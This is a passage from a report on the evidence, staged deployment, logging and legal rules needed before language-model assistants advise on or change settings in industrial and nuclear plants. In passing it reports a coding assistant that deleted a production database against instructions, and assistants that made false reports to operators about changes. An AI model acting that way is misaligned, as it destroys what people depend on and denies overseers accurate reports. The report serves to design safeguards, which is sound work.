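| Task | Assess a power increase | Propose setpoints after a fault | Choose one control-rod command | Bring one measurement into a band | Answer exam questions |
| Conditions | One idle test loop | Three simulated faults | Simulator, one starting position | One working air-drying plant | 14 past papers |
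| Failure | Not defined | No accepted proposal before retries run out | Power more than 5% off target | Band not reached | Wrong option |
| Failure rate | None given | 2 of 30 | 53 of 2,000 | 2 of 14 | 20% |
| Range | None possible | 1% to 22% | 2% to 3.5% | 2% to 43% | 17% to 23% |

Four of the five studies define failure clearly enough for someone else to count it, which most product descriptions don't do. The test conditions are the weakest part of the evidence, because none of the studies drew its cases from the mix of situations in a working plant. Their failure rates therefore don't predict how often an assistant would fail there. The lowest rate comes from one of the narrowest tasks. The 30 runs in the second study cover only three faults, so its range is weak evidence about any other fault.

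The definitions also leave out failures that matter in a plant, such as false reports to the operator and harmful proposals that the checker accepted. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers typically demonstrate each method on one task and one plant, and rarely connect the model to the safety mechanisms that a plant would require.

### Evidence to suit the authority

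A plant needs a different case for a search tool than for an assistant that changes settings. The following table synthesizes the evidence discussed so far. It doesn't reproduce any standard's requirements.

| What the assistant may do | Evidence that would suit it |
|---|---|
| Find and explain documents | Several hundred real questions drawn at random, with each answer checked against its source; a separate count for questions about incidents |
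| Advise a person who acts | Repeated runs on each type of fault, including double faults and bad sensors; trained operators working with and without the assistant, with some of its advice deliberately wrong; a silent trial in the plant |
| Change setpoints within limits | All of the above; a verified safety layer; calculations for combinations of permitted settings; tests of delays and lost connections; live operation that starts with very narrow limits |
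| Perform a protective function | Everything IEC 61508 requires of the complete function, from sensor to valve; no published test of a language model comes close |

The limits in the third row have to be in code. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

### From silent trials to live changes

In a silent trial, which Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment, the assistant receives live data and records what it would do, but its proposals don't reach the equipment or the operators. This tests the assistant on real sensors and in the plant's true mix of situations without putting anything at risk. Operators shouldn't see the proposals, because engineers will later compare them with what the operators did.

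That comparison is hard to score. If the assistant suggested 68 °C and the operator chose 71 °C, nobody can observe what would have happened at 68 °C. Agreement doesn't prove that the assistant was right either, since both may have relied on the same bad reading. A silent trial also tests only single decisions, because the operator's actions determine the state of the plant before each new suggestion. In live use, the assistant's first change would alter the readings behind its second.

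At 1,000 changes a year, a three-month trial gives about 250 proposals. If none is harmful, the failure rate under the trial's conditions is probably below 1.2%.

The plant can then increase the assistant's authority in stages. The assistant might first only show its proposals to operators, then carry out the ones they approve, and later make half-degree changes without approval. The AMLAS guidance gives a medical example of the first stage, in which a hospital uses a system for diagnosing eye disease but clinicians make every decision for six months. Managers should decide in advance which results would justify each increase in authority and which would reverse it, because after months of smooth operation it is tempting to explain a failure away.

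Success at one stage is weaker evidence for the next than it appears. While operators approve each change, the results depend on both the assistant and the operators. If the operators rejected 30 bad proposals out of 1,000 and the plant ran perfectly, the assistant might have made those 30 bad changes had it not needed approval. The plant therefore has to count rejected proposals as well as bad outcomes.

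For conventional systems, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, which builds confidence gradually from operating experience. Strong evidence that a system contains no faults, combined with n hours of failure-free testing, can support confidence in about 10n more hours without failure. A system that must eventually run for a billion hours may need confidence in only 100,000 hours for its first year, when few copies exist, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start. Each year's experience then supports a larger deployment the next year.

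They warn that AI may not qualify for the tenfold gain, which comes from understanding why the system works. Without that understanding, an observer who has seen 250 harmless proposals and has no other evidence would put the chance that the next 1,000 are all harmless at only 20%. At every stage, safety has to come from the limits on the assistant, because its record isn't strong enough evidence that it is safe.

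### Recording what goes wrong

A safety case stays useful only if the plant checks it against experience. Vyas and colleagues would record every proposal as a structured action, together with the plant information the model received, the checker's verdict and the outcome. They consider this record non-negotiable for industrial use. The false reports in Korea showed that it should come from the safety layer and the control system.

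AMLAS adds a list of predicted errors, written before deployment, with a planned response to each. For the reactor assistant, the list might include late answers, invented equipment, repeated small increases and reports of changes that never happened. If an unlisted error occurs, it counts as a defeater for the side claim that the hazard analysis was complete. The engineers then have to fix it and look for related errors.

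Serious incidents will be rare, so the plant should also count smaller signs of trouble, such as commands refused by the safety layer, changes by the assistant that operators reversed, and alarms in the hour after a change. A rise in refusals from 5% to 15% would be worth investigating even if the safety layer stopped every one of those commands. The logging software may also need protection from faults. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, where people had great difficulty proving that the software had failed.

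### When the model, the prompt or the plant changes

Evidence about one version of a system may be worthless for the next. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testers thoroughly checked their method for judging results, but they did so for the previous version of the system, and the requirements have changed slightly since. The old check doesn't cover the changed requirements, and it has no weight as evidence unless the testers know which parts of the method those changes affect.

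An assistant changes more often than most plant equipment. The provider may update the model, an engineer may reword the prompt, and someone may add a manual to the document store. Vyas and colleagues recommend keeping a set of recorded faults and replaying it after every update. The new version passes if the checker accepts its proposals, even if the wording differs from the old answers. They also advise checking the output format, because an update is more likely to break the format than the model's reasoning, and software can easily detect format errors.

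Replaying faults catches large regressions but can't restore the original level of confidence, since 50 replays without a failure are still consistent with a 6% failure rate. Developers who see the same 50 faults after each update will also start to fit the prompt to them, so some of the faults should be new each time. A checker that accepted a bad proposal before will probably accept it again.

Changes to the plant are easier to overlook because nobody edits any software. A new valve, a different feedstock or a year's buildup of deposits can invalidate both the digital twin and the calculation showing that no permitted setpoint leads to a trip. The plant's ordinary procedure for approving modifications should therefore include a check that the case for using the assistant still holds.

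A case that depends mainly on the safety layer takes much less work to maintain. After a model update, the subclaims about fixed limits and the protection system still hold, and only those about the assistant's choices and the operators' responses need new evidence. If the case depends mainly on the model's success rate, the plant has to rebuild it after each update. A plant that runs an open model on site can choose when to update, whereas a cloud provider may withdraw an old version before the plant has finished testing its replacement.

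### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, but no law described here sets a maximum error rate for an industrial assistant. An assistant can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants aren't among those utilities, so an assistant there would normally have to qualify as a safety component of a regulated product. A tool that only searches manuals would usually not qualify either way.

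For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, automatic logs, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

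The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires third-party assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this covers a model that stops learning before it is sold. A supplier whose assistant performs a safety function in a machine should also check the amended AI Act to see how the two laws apply together.

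US nuclear law is stricter about who may act. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls. Operating other equipment that can affect the reactor's power requires the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. An assistant that moved control rods on its own initiative would be very hard to reconcile with this rule, though the rule may change because the NRC is revising many of its regulations under a 2025 executive order. In Britain, nuclear site licences require the site's operator to produce and assess safety cases covering any equipment that affects safety, whether or not it uses AI.

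### What standards and guidance say

Guidance doesn't bind a plant by itself, though regulators often treat it as a description of good practice. In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States jointly published principles for AI in nuclear applications, advising developers to consider the consequences of a failure and how much autonomy the AI has. In their December 2025 guidance, which is also advisory, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners warned against letting language models make safety decisions.

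International standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report, which offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. It covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The reactor assistant belongs to the second group.

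TS 22440, a successor with actual requirements, is in preparation. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three uses, to be applied together with existing safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

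Until those parts are final, plants have to use standards that predate language models. The software tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mention artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and advises against it at SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice. The entry applies to software that corrects its own faults and isn't a general ban on AI, but it shows how different language models are from the techniques the standard favours.

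IEC 61511, the version for process plants, has no rules specific to language models, but one of its general rules is important for the setpoint case. If a control system doesn't itself meet the standard, the plant may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An assistant that changes setpoints is in effect part of that control system. So the hypothetical claim of one extra demand in ten years is already close to the best figure the plant could use for the whole control system, however well the assistant performs in tests.
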